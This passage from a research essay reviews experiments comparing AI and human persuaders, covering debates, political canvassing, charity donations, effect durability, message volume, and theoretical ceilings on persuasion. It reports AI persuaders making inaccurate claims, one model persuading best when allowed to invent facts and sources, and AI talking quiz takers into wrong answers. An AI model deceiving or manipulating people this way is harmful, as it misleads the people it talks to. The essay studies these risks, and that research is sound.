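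Experienced debaters were harder to beat. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) describes a team of AI agents that performed as well as ten human debaters or better, but a larger contest, reported in *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), was effectively a draw. Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama won 51.2% of the 500 verdicts, but the margin of error would be about four points either way even if all the verdicts were independent. Llama's average score ranked sixth out of 21. The judges thought it clearer and more confident than the humans but no more convincing.

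Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined the research available up to May 2025. They found seven studies that met their standards, including those by Salvi and by Liu, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants in all. To put different scales on the same footing, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction is

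g = (average result with AI − average result with people) / standard deviation

The combined g was 0.02, with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, a g of 0.02 would be a difference of half a point, and a g of 0.09 would be just over two points.

Although the average was zero, AI probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between the 12 comparisons was more than chance would produce. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old, and seven used a single written message rather than a conversation. When they analysed model, format and subject together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages. But in the same analysis, GPT-3 came out as more persuasive relative to people than GPT-4. The analysis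 fitted six numbers to 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn against reading much into it.

By this point, AI had beaten ordinary people in some conversations and tied with experienced debaters, but nobody had tested the best models against human experts who had good reasons to win.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They revised and extended this work in November 2026. The experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

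The first three experiments were about political opinions. Each conversation covered one of ten positions on UK policy, and the listener's attitude was measured as the average of three ratings from 0 to 100. The listener and persuader took turns typing, usually for six turns and 14 minutes, and the listener could end the conversation after the second turn. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

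The four experiments used six AI models in total, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. For the political conversations, the researchers told each model to persuade by providing information. This instruction gave the models a form of preparation too, because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had identified this strategy as the most effective after experiments with 76,977 people.

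The human persuaders came from four groups. The first, ordinary Prolific users, provided a baseline. The second were Prolific users who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament, which the researchers held to find talented amateurs. The third were world championship debaters, who chose their own issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each. The fourth were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers received the issues a week early and earned £140 an hour. The experts could also win cash bonuses of £1,000.

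The AI beat all four groups:

| Human persuaders | Number of people | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The 95% range for the AI's lead over the canvassers is 4.3 to 7.5 points. The canvassers moved listeners by 6.9 points compared with the control group, which puts the AI's effect at about 12.8 points, nearly twice as large. The AI's lead over the debaters depends on which AI conversations one includes. It rises to 6.0 points if one counts only those from the debaters' own experiment, and it was still 4.1 points in a later experiment where the debaters received coaching.

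Expertise made less difference than one might expect. World championship debaters were only 3.6 points better than ordinary people, a smaller gap than the one between the debaters and the AI. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament amateurs, but the two groups were in different experiments, so the comparison is rough.

Because an average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each persuader in the first two experiments separately. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. The estimates cover fewer than 318 people, because 43 debaters have a second estimate from after coaching. Each debater held only about 18 conversations before coaching, which is too few to measure one person precisely. The estimated spread between persuaders is more informative. Within a group, their effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points,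 so a debater would have to be more than six standard deviations above the average debater to match the AI. It is therefore very unlikely that any of these debaters was that persuasive, but this is only weak evidence about people the researchers didn't recruit.

Dropouts, tired human persuaders and repeat participants don't seem to explain the AI's lead. Between 3.5% and 5% of listeners dropped out before giving their final answer, and in two of the experiments fewer dropped out after talking to an AI. But the AI stayed ahead even when the researchers made assumptions about the missing answers that were unfavourable to it. The human persuaders didn't get worse over a series of conversations. Some listeners took part several times, but the AI also led in their first sessions. It led in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined.

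These experiments establish the weak version of the claim that machines will out-persuade people. AI is better on average than champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing a stranger's stated opinion about policy in a short text conversation. Unlike most tests with Werewolf, the experiments used human listeners, who were free to leave.

These experiments don't come close to supporting the strong claim that AI can get almost anyone to do almost anything. After a shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale, most people who started with a firm view are still on the same side.

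### Giving to Save the Children

Persuading people to agree with you is easier than persuading them to act, and the same technique may not work for both. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes and real political actions in experiments with 14,779 people, and found that AI's effects on the two could be unrelated. An AI that changed more opinions than human persuaders therefore wouldn't necessarily raise more donations.

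The fourth experiment tested this with 2,888 listeners and 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a 95% range from 11.3 to 18.1. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave after talking to Claude also gave about 13 pence more on average.

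Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as "more than 3x" as effective, but the lead in pence is more reliable than that ratio. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, partly because the control group had only 341 people. The ratio changes a great deal over that range, though Claude would be ahead in any case.

Linch objects that the result is overstated because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound, which may reveal little about ordinary donations. The listeners were also giving from a bonus that the researchers had only just promised them. The contest was still fair, since Claude and the canvassers made the same request under the same conditions. But people may hand over 20 pence of a bonus because an argument sounded good, and think much harder about a monthly payment from their bank account.

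### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their listeners. For the political experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, between five and ten months after their conversations. These were the effects in points, compared with the control group:

| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% range for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
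| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI was still ahead, but most of its effect had gone, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The AI kept about 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders kept about 5%, but the ranges are too wide to conclude that opinions last longer when they come from an AI. If the true human figure were at the top of its range, the human persuaders would have kept about a quarter of their original effect.

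The follow-up helps address an old worry about such experiments, that listeners may report a change of mind to please the researchers. Someone who was only being polite has little reason to keep it up ten months later, so at least part of the shift was probably real. The 11 points that didn't last could have been real changes of opinion that faded, or partly politeness, and the follow-up can't distinguish between the two.

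Two measurements also can't show when the effect faded, which matters a lot for a political campaign. If most of the effect lasts for a fortnight, a conversation just before polling day could still change a vote, but an effect that disappears overnight would be almost useless. The researchers registered plans in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up, which leaves somewhat more room for choices in the analysis. However, people came back at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a person, so different return rates are unlikely to explain the AI's remaining lead.

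About four and a half months after their conversations, the donors received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. This time neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The gap between them was 1.4 pence, with a range from −2.2 to 5.0 pence. A charity may not mind much if a donor's enthusiasm fades, because it keeps the first gift, but one that depends on monthly donors would.

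### Speech, trust and larger requests

Every persuader in these experiments had to type. Canvassers and politicians may lose much of their skill when nobody can hear or see them, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in speech or face to face, where rapport and standing could count for more. But they also cite earlier research that found political messages on video only slightly more persuasive than similar messages in text, and another experiment in which adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. So it would be rash to assume that being heard and seen would win the human experts back five points. No one knows how much it would help them against AI, because the two have only competed in text.

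The persuaders and listeners were also strangers to each other. People trust a friend or a family doctor because of years of contact, and an AI that beats an unknown canvasser might lose to either of them. The widow in the earlier example might ring her son before giving money to a fundraiser, and his opinion could easily outweigh ten minutes of well-chosen facts. The experiments also didn't include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

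The listeners had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to have a conversation. People who would never do that may be harder to persuade or not reply at all.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns requests that require a real sacrifice from the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues name votes, large or regular donations and compliance with public-health policy as cases where the result could be different. The experiment's £1 bonus was also far smaller than the donations AppcoUK normally raises. The firm raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Claude's lead over the firm's canvassers was less than 15 pence. The canvassers may be much better at asking for £36.50 than for pennies, but the experiment didn't test this.

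## Why the AI persuaders won

Stockfish makes one move for each of its opponent's and wins because its moves are better. The AI that beat the debaters and canvassers could have won in the same way, by choosing better arguments or judging more accurately what would sway each listener. But it also wrote far more than its human rivals, an option that chess players don't have. In the second of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much the extra writing mattered by trying to make the debaters and the AI each more like the other.

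### Coaching the debaters

People got better at Go after programs overtook them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research by Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that superhuman AI had improved human decisions by making them more novel. If debaters could learn from AI in the same way, AI's lead in persuasion might not last.

Of the 56 debaters, 43 came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. Chess players review lost games with Stockfish in much the same way. The debaters then argued the same issues again for the same bonuses.

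The coached persuaders wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. A checkable claim is one that somebody could look up, such as "Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007." But the coached persuaders' effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% range −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

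Eight hours isn't long compared with the years Go players have had, but typing is probably a bigger obstacle. Go players can play a better move as quickly as the old one, while debaters who learn that long, factual messages work still have to type them. After coaching, the debaters took 110 seconds per message, up from 95. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so a canvasser with a file of prepared answers might do better outside the experiment.

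### Slowing the AI down

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. It wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, while a coached debater wrote about 280. The researchers describe this as a difference in throughput, or how much text a persuader can produce in a given time.

To see what the AI could do without this advantage, they held back its replies for about 92 seconds and asked for messages as short as the debaters'. Language models don't reliably stick to a word limit, so the researchers changed the requested length every day:

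requested length = (target − share of conversations done × average length so far) / (1 − share done)

Suppose the target is 51 words, and halfway through the experiment the AI's messages have averaged 60. The researchers then ask for (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. The method worked fairly well, and the messages averaged 55 words in the end.

The slowed AI tied with the coached championship debaters, which is a very good result but not a superhuman one. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6. The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the AI at full speed, although listeners stayed in the conversation for about as long.

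Earlier research on single messages supports this. In a 2025 study summarised by Bocconi University, Röttger, Hackenburg and others showed messages of around 200 words to nearly 26,000 Americans. Messages written by AI moved opinion by 5.8 points on average, about as much as messages written by people.

### Chess without search

Researchers have also handicapped chess programs by removing their search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a neural network on positions from 10 million games, with Stockfish's score for every legal move. The network estimates its chance of winning after each move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without working through the opponent's replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. *Mastering Chess with a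 Transformer Model* (2024), which describes a similar network, gives the same assessment.

The chess program without search and the AI persuader without its extra words each perform about as well as a human expert. But search helps the program choose a better move, and it still makes only one move per turn, whereas the AI persuader's extra words all went to the listener. Its messages were more than five times as long as a debater's, which is more like getting five moves for every one of the opponent's.

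The network's skill also came indirectly from search, because it learned from the scores of Stockfish, which searches through possible moves. Producing those scores took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. No comparable program can score each possible reply in a conversation for a language model to learn from.

The slowed AI didn't use its 92 seconds to improve its replies. An AI that used the time to write several replies and compare them might have beaten the debaters, but the experiment didn't include one.

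### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput helped because it let the AI give listeners more information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Slowing it also lowered its ratings most on the two questions about information. Listeners' scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while their scores for feeling understood and for enjoying the conversation fell by between 6 and 7.

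The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, such as those with debaters or with a particular AI model. They plotted each group's persuasive effect against its average number of claims, on a scale where every doubling counts equally. The fit had an R² of 0.89, where 1 would mean that the number of claims predicted every group's effect exactly and 0 that it didn't help predict it at all. Groups of human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive.

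When the researchers counted only accurate claims, R² fell to 0.75, so inaccurate claims seem to have helped too. Listeners were bad at spotting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Why would more claims persuade people? Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations, which their data can't tell apart:

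- Each claim may add a little to the effect.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener.
- Listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

If the fundraiser gives the widow 37 facts about his charity, she might be won over by all of them together, by a single fact about a clinic in the town where she grew up, or by the feeling that anyone who knows so much must be right. If it was the clinic, a fundraiser who understood her could have mentioned only that, but giving many facts can make up for not knowing the listener.

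### What the correlation doesn't prove

An R² of 0.89 is less conclusive than it sounds, because it describes 13 averages from groups that differed in much more than their number of claims. The slowed AI is better evidence because the researchers assigned listeners to it at random, but slowing it changed the length, speed and content of its messages. To isolate the effect of claims, researchers would have to vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

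Some other evidence supports the claims as an explanation. They predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when the researchers analysed both together. Scientific American reports that chatbots arguing for a US presidential candidate were less persuasive if they didn't use evidence. Confident wording is a weaker explanation. In earlier research it helped to explain an AI's lead over paid human persuaders, but in these conversations the AI used fewer words of emphasis than people did.

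The coached debaters fit the pattern less well. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% rise, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 claims but did no better than they did. The AI had lost 4.2 points when it went from 37 claims to 12, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, the debaters should have been about 3.6 points behind the slowed AI.

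This is a rough calculation, but Hackenburg and colleagues' own analysis also slightly favours the debaters. Comparing conversations with equal numbers of claims, they estimate that people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, with a range from −0.1 to 3.0. Without the slowed AI, the estimate is 0.9 points in the AI's favour, again within the margin of error. Neither estimate is clear evidence that the AI's claims were individually more persuasive than people's.

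### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The 2025 project by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which had supplied the AI's instruction to persuade with information, also compared AI persuaders with one another. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. These were the gains from some of the changes the researchers studied:

| Change | Gain in points |
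|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Choosing the most promising of 12 or more replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
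| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Later training can therefore matter more than model size. It may also help explain why *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found clear differences between seven leading models, with Claude models the most persuasive.

Choosing among replies is the method most like a chess program's. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect, like a chess program that scores its possible moves without looking further ahead. With this method, a small model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

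The reward model's gain also suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Open models that used the reward model made only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. Some of the replies it chose were therefore probably better in other ways. Overall, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the project's conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

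The researchers tried eight instructions, and two that rely on understanding the listener did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These were moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking questions and listening without judgement. People might be better than AI at both, but in the 2026 experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, values or questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

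### The cost in accuracy

Models that used more facts got more of them wrong. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 project were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

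Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes a simple explanation for the models' false claims, that anyone who needs a million facts will eventually "run out of good ones". These claims look more like a by-product than the reason for the models' success. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment with written arguments, however, Claude was most persuasive when it was allowed to invent facts and sources.

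### Listeners who argue back less

Part of an AI's advantage may come from how listeners treat it. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI. He explains that arguing back strengthens people's own view by making them think of more reasons for it. For example, someone who says "Yes, but it's easier to get motivated in the morning" gives herself another reason to exercise then.

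The AI's advantage also shrank when Tomaino told participants that the AI could be persuaded, when he gave them the goal of persuading their partner, and when they received a single message that they couldn't reply to.

Other researchers haven't found the same effect. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a model argued against doubtful beliefs held by 955 people, and whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert made no significant difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people who thought their partner was an AI felt more pressured, but there was no clear difference in how much they argued back. People may be willing to leave an AI's arguments unanswered when the subject is exercise, but not when it is a belief that matters to them.

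The magazine Reason reports that participants in Salvi's debates also agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI. But those participants were guessing, and some may have guessed "AI" because they had just lost the argument.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell listeners who their partner was, so Tomaino's effect can't easily explain the AI's lead over the experts. But some listeners must have suspected they were talking to an AI when 300 words arrived within a second. Listeners rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like, so it may have lost some persuasiveness because they argued back more. Long, fast messages may also give people less chance to think of objections, whoever they believe is writing.

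### Reading the listener

Information about the listener helped the AI only a little, which suggests that it didn't win by understanding people better. In the 2025 project, some models received the listener's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also used details such as age and political party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1 point.

This is weak support for Hinton's claim that AI gains from knowing its target. Salvi's experiment gives more support, since GPT-4 did well when it had personal information, while human debaters gained nothing from having it. But that experiment had 900 participants, compared with nearly 77,000 in the other study. Salvi and colleagues also point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that tailoring a message relies on people responding to it differently, and other researchers dispute that they do.

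Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested more directly whether an AI works out what its listener thinks. In their game, the persuader, either a person or OpenAI's o3, had to get a target to choose proposal A over B and C. The target initially preferred C and would switch to B if it knew everything. It would choose A only after learning two particular facts and not certain others, so a persuader who revealed too much would lose.

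In half the games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other half it had to ask. The target was first a simple program that considered only the facts, then a person playing an assigned role, and finally a person with their own views. These were the success rates:

| Target | Had to ask: o3 | Had to ask: people | Could see: o3 | Could see: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
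| Person in a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 was poor at finding out what it needed to know. It revealed more than five facts per game on average and succeeded 6% of the time, while choosing facts at random would have succeeded up to 7.5% of the time. Yet with real people, it did at least as well as human persuaders. In games where persuaders had to ask people about their own views to learn them, o3 asked 0.6 questions and gave 5.1 facts per game, while human persuaders asked 1.3 questions and gave 2.6 facts.

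UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in conversations about lifestyle choices. GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as the human persuaders, who were better at asking questions. GPT-4 was also more agreeable and gave practical help, such as recommending vegan brands, so volume may not have been its only advantage.

The 94% in the table is the best evidence that AI can use what it knows about a person to persuade them. When o3 could see people's values, it did far better than human persuaders who had the same information. The figure comes from only 18 games, but o3's lead over the human persuaders was statistically significant. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 is good at working out which facts will persuade someone but bad at finding out what that person thinks.

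Other skills may also have helped Claude in the donation experiment. Donors rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, with the largest gap for helping them plan how to give. They also found Claude more empathetic. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. They also didn't test a slowed Claude on donations, so nobody knows whether volume explains its lead there.

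On policy opinions, the AI's measured lead over experts comes mainly from how much information it can deliver. There is no evidence so far that it understood its listeners better than the debaters did. But o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at asking questions. A model that could find out what people value and use it as well as o3 did might beat the debaters even at 55 words a message.

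## How much room is there above the best human persuader?

Premise 4 was that persuasion, like chess, leaves a lot of room above the best human performance. AI's lead over champion debaters shows that there is some room, at least in typed conversation. It doesn't show how much, because it measures the ability of current AI, not the limit of what any persuader could achieve.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

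Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is very little room above the best human persuader. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that games mislead people about superintelligence. Machines dominate chess because people are slow, but "speed limitations are irrelevant in most areas", since few tasks need rapid calculation or fast reactions. In many areas the limit is "irreducible error", which comes from chance and which no amount of ability can remove. For example, nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run.

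They give forecasting and persuasion as two areas where people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those humans work in teams and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admit that this isn't fully precise, because they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience.

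### AI against professional forecasters

Forecasting is the easier half to test, because events settle who was right. The forecasting website Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of AI bots with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where 0 means that both teams did equally well:

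| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports similar results on a separate test. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake, but the scores support his new view. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had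 taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform people, so a tie between the teams doesn't refute them. Wilson also reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot last summer. But the prediction looked much safer when the bots were 20 points behind. If people are near the limit, the bots should now improve little or not at all. The change between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance, which is consistent with a limit but would also be unsurprising for two contests a few months apart. The next few seasons should be more informative.

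### Acting against self-interest

AI has already out-persuaded trained people, but when researchers slowed it to the debaters' pace, its lead over them disappeared. As in chess, human slowness therefore matters a great deal in typed conversation, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for expecting no AI lead doesn't hold there.

They could fairly reply that slow typing may be, like limited patience, one of the minor weaknesses they were unsure how to treat. The prediction was also mainly about teams with simple tools, for example three canvassers sharing a keyboard and a searchable file of arguments, whereas the debaters in the experiments worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text.

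A better reply is that the prediction was about getting people to act against their own self-interest, which the experiments hardly tested. People lose nothing by changing their minds about the voting age. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier test in which an AI tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. The listeners who talked to Claude about Save the Children had only £1 to give.

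The quiz experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in which Claude competed with paid human persuaders, comes closer. Wrong answers cost the quiz takers money, and Claude was better than the people at talking them into wrong answers. But the sums were small, the human persuaders had no special training, and the quiz takers presumably thought they were choosing the right answer. A widow who empties her savings account for a fake charity similarly believes she is doing good. AI's skill at misleading people makes the prediction look doubtful for victims of fraud, but the experiments offer almost no evidence about whether AI can persuade people to harm themselves when they know what they are giving up.

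### A ceiling that one can calculate

Economists have worked out the exact upper limit for one kind of persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks guilt is 30% likely and convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order, but he must report the results truthfully, and the judge knows how reliable each test is.

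In 100 such cases, 30 defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor orders no tests, and convicts 30 if he orders a perfectly accurate test. He does best with a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half the people it incriminates are guilty, which just meets her standard, so she convicts all 60.

No other test can beat this. Let q be the share of cases that end in conviction. At least half of the convicted defendants must be guilty, or the judge would not have convicted them, and only 0.3 of all defendants are guilty. So

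0.5 × q ≤ 0.3

q ≤ 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

In general, the largest share of cases a prosecutor can win is the judge's starting belief in guilt divided by the belief she requires to convict. If she starts out 30% sure and needs to be 90% sure, the best prosecutor can win only 0.3/0.9, or a third, of his cases.

The formula doesn't include the prosecutor's intelligence. Skill helps, since a prosecutor who chooses the best test wins twice as many cases as one who simply reveals the truth. But a good law student could find that test, and a superintelligent machine could do no better, just as it could do no better than a careful person at noughts and crosses.

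Real listeners differ from the judge in ways that move the ceiling. Several of them raise it:

- The judge allows for the prosecutor's choice of tests. People often forget that a speaker picked the facts. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a listener's feeling of having learned a lot.
- The judge's standard of proof is fixed. A persuader who frightens or flatters someone may get them to act on weaker evidence.
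- The prosecutor can't lie. A real persuader can, which helps if the listener is trusting, though it backfires if she expects lies and stops believing anything.

Others lower it. The widow can hang up on the fundraiser, whereas the judge has to hear the evidence. The courtroom example also has nobody arguing the other side. If a defence lawyer could order further tests after the prosecutor had finished, the defence could undo nearly every conviction in which the judge was exactly 50% sure of guilt. It would use a test that occasionally proves guilt and otherwise leaves her slightly below 50%. The prosecutor would then do best to order the perfectly accurate test, and the conviction rate would fall back to 30%.

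Extra persuasive ability helps only to the extent that listeners make mistakes or have no one to correct them. Similarly, poker programs that play an equilibrium strategy win money from their opponents' mistakes. The room above the best human persuader depends on how many mistakes people make that human persuaders haven't yet learned to exploit, which we can't determine by mathematical proof.

### Chess with missing pieces

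Skill is also only one of the things that a persuader needs, and chess gives some idea of how far it can make up for the lack of others. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. Volunteers have adapted the chess program Leela to play this way, with these results among others:

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Won 14–2 |
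| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Its queen, against an opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| A rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | Slow (at least 90 minutes for the human) | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

Nakamura's scores are from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Xiong's scores are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and the slow-game scores are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

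Skill can make up for more missing pieces than chess players used to expect. For decades they assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game. In the slow games here, everyone who beat Leela played with an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by the website Lichess.

But even a superhuman chess engine can lose to a person if it starts far enough behind. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess, Leela without a rook is an even match for someone rated about 2400. By the Elo formula, Magnus Carlsen, rated 2804, could expect to score about 91 points in 100 games against it. He could expect about one point in 100 games against Stockfish with equal pieces.

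People also do better against Leela when they have more time. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but like one rated 2321 in the slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes a match in which the grandmaster Awonder Liang had an extra knight. He lost six and drew four of the ten games played at three minutes each plus two seconds a move, then won one and drew three of the other four. Similarly, the widow gives herself more time when she tells a fundraiser that she will think about it and ring back tomorrow.

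Persuaders also draw on the listener's trust, a shared past, money or a job to offer, and the power to punish. Many persuasive bosses would fail if they didn't control their employees' pay. An AI that contacts a stranger usually has none of these resources, so getting almost anyone to do almost anything would be like winning at chess with most of its pieces missing. The comparison has limits because an AI, unlike a chess player missing a rook, can gain what it lacks by performing well. It can earn trust over months of useful advice, and its owner can also give it money to spend.

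### Long plans and large claims

People use "superhuman persuasion" for anything from a slightly better salesman to mind control. A leader who gets followers to devote their lives to a cause falls between these extremes, as does a system that does the same to millions of people at once, with a different approach for each. The experiments show AI beating experts only near the bottom of this range.

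Mind control looks out of reach for a chatbot. To make a particular person do any chosen thing, an AI would need to predict her reactions in great detail and control much of what she sees and hears, and it can do little of either through a text conversation. It is harder to judge whether an AI could match a charismatic leader. Such leaders usually rose in a crisis that suited them, and few have repeated their success in a different country or time, so we can't tell how much of their influence came from skill that an AI could learn. If an AI did match one, running a million copies of it might require no extra skill, provided it could reach that many people.

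Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI's advantage over people should shrink as plans get longer, because in a complicated world small uncertainties grow until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Powerful computer models beat such rules at predicting the weather a few days ahead, but not a few months ahead. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very useful for work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, but to have less of an advantage in running a company for a decade. They also note that in Sweden, the chief executives of large companies scored lower on army cognitive tests than doctors did, though they earned about three times as much.

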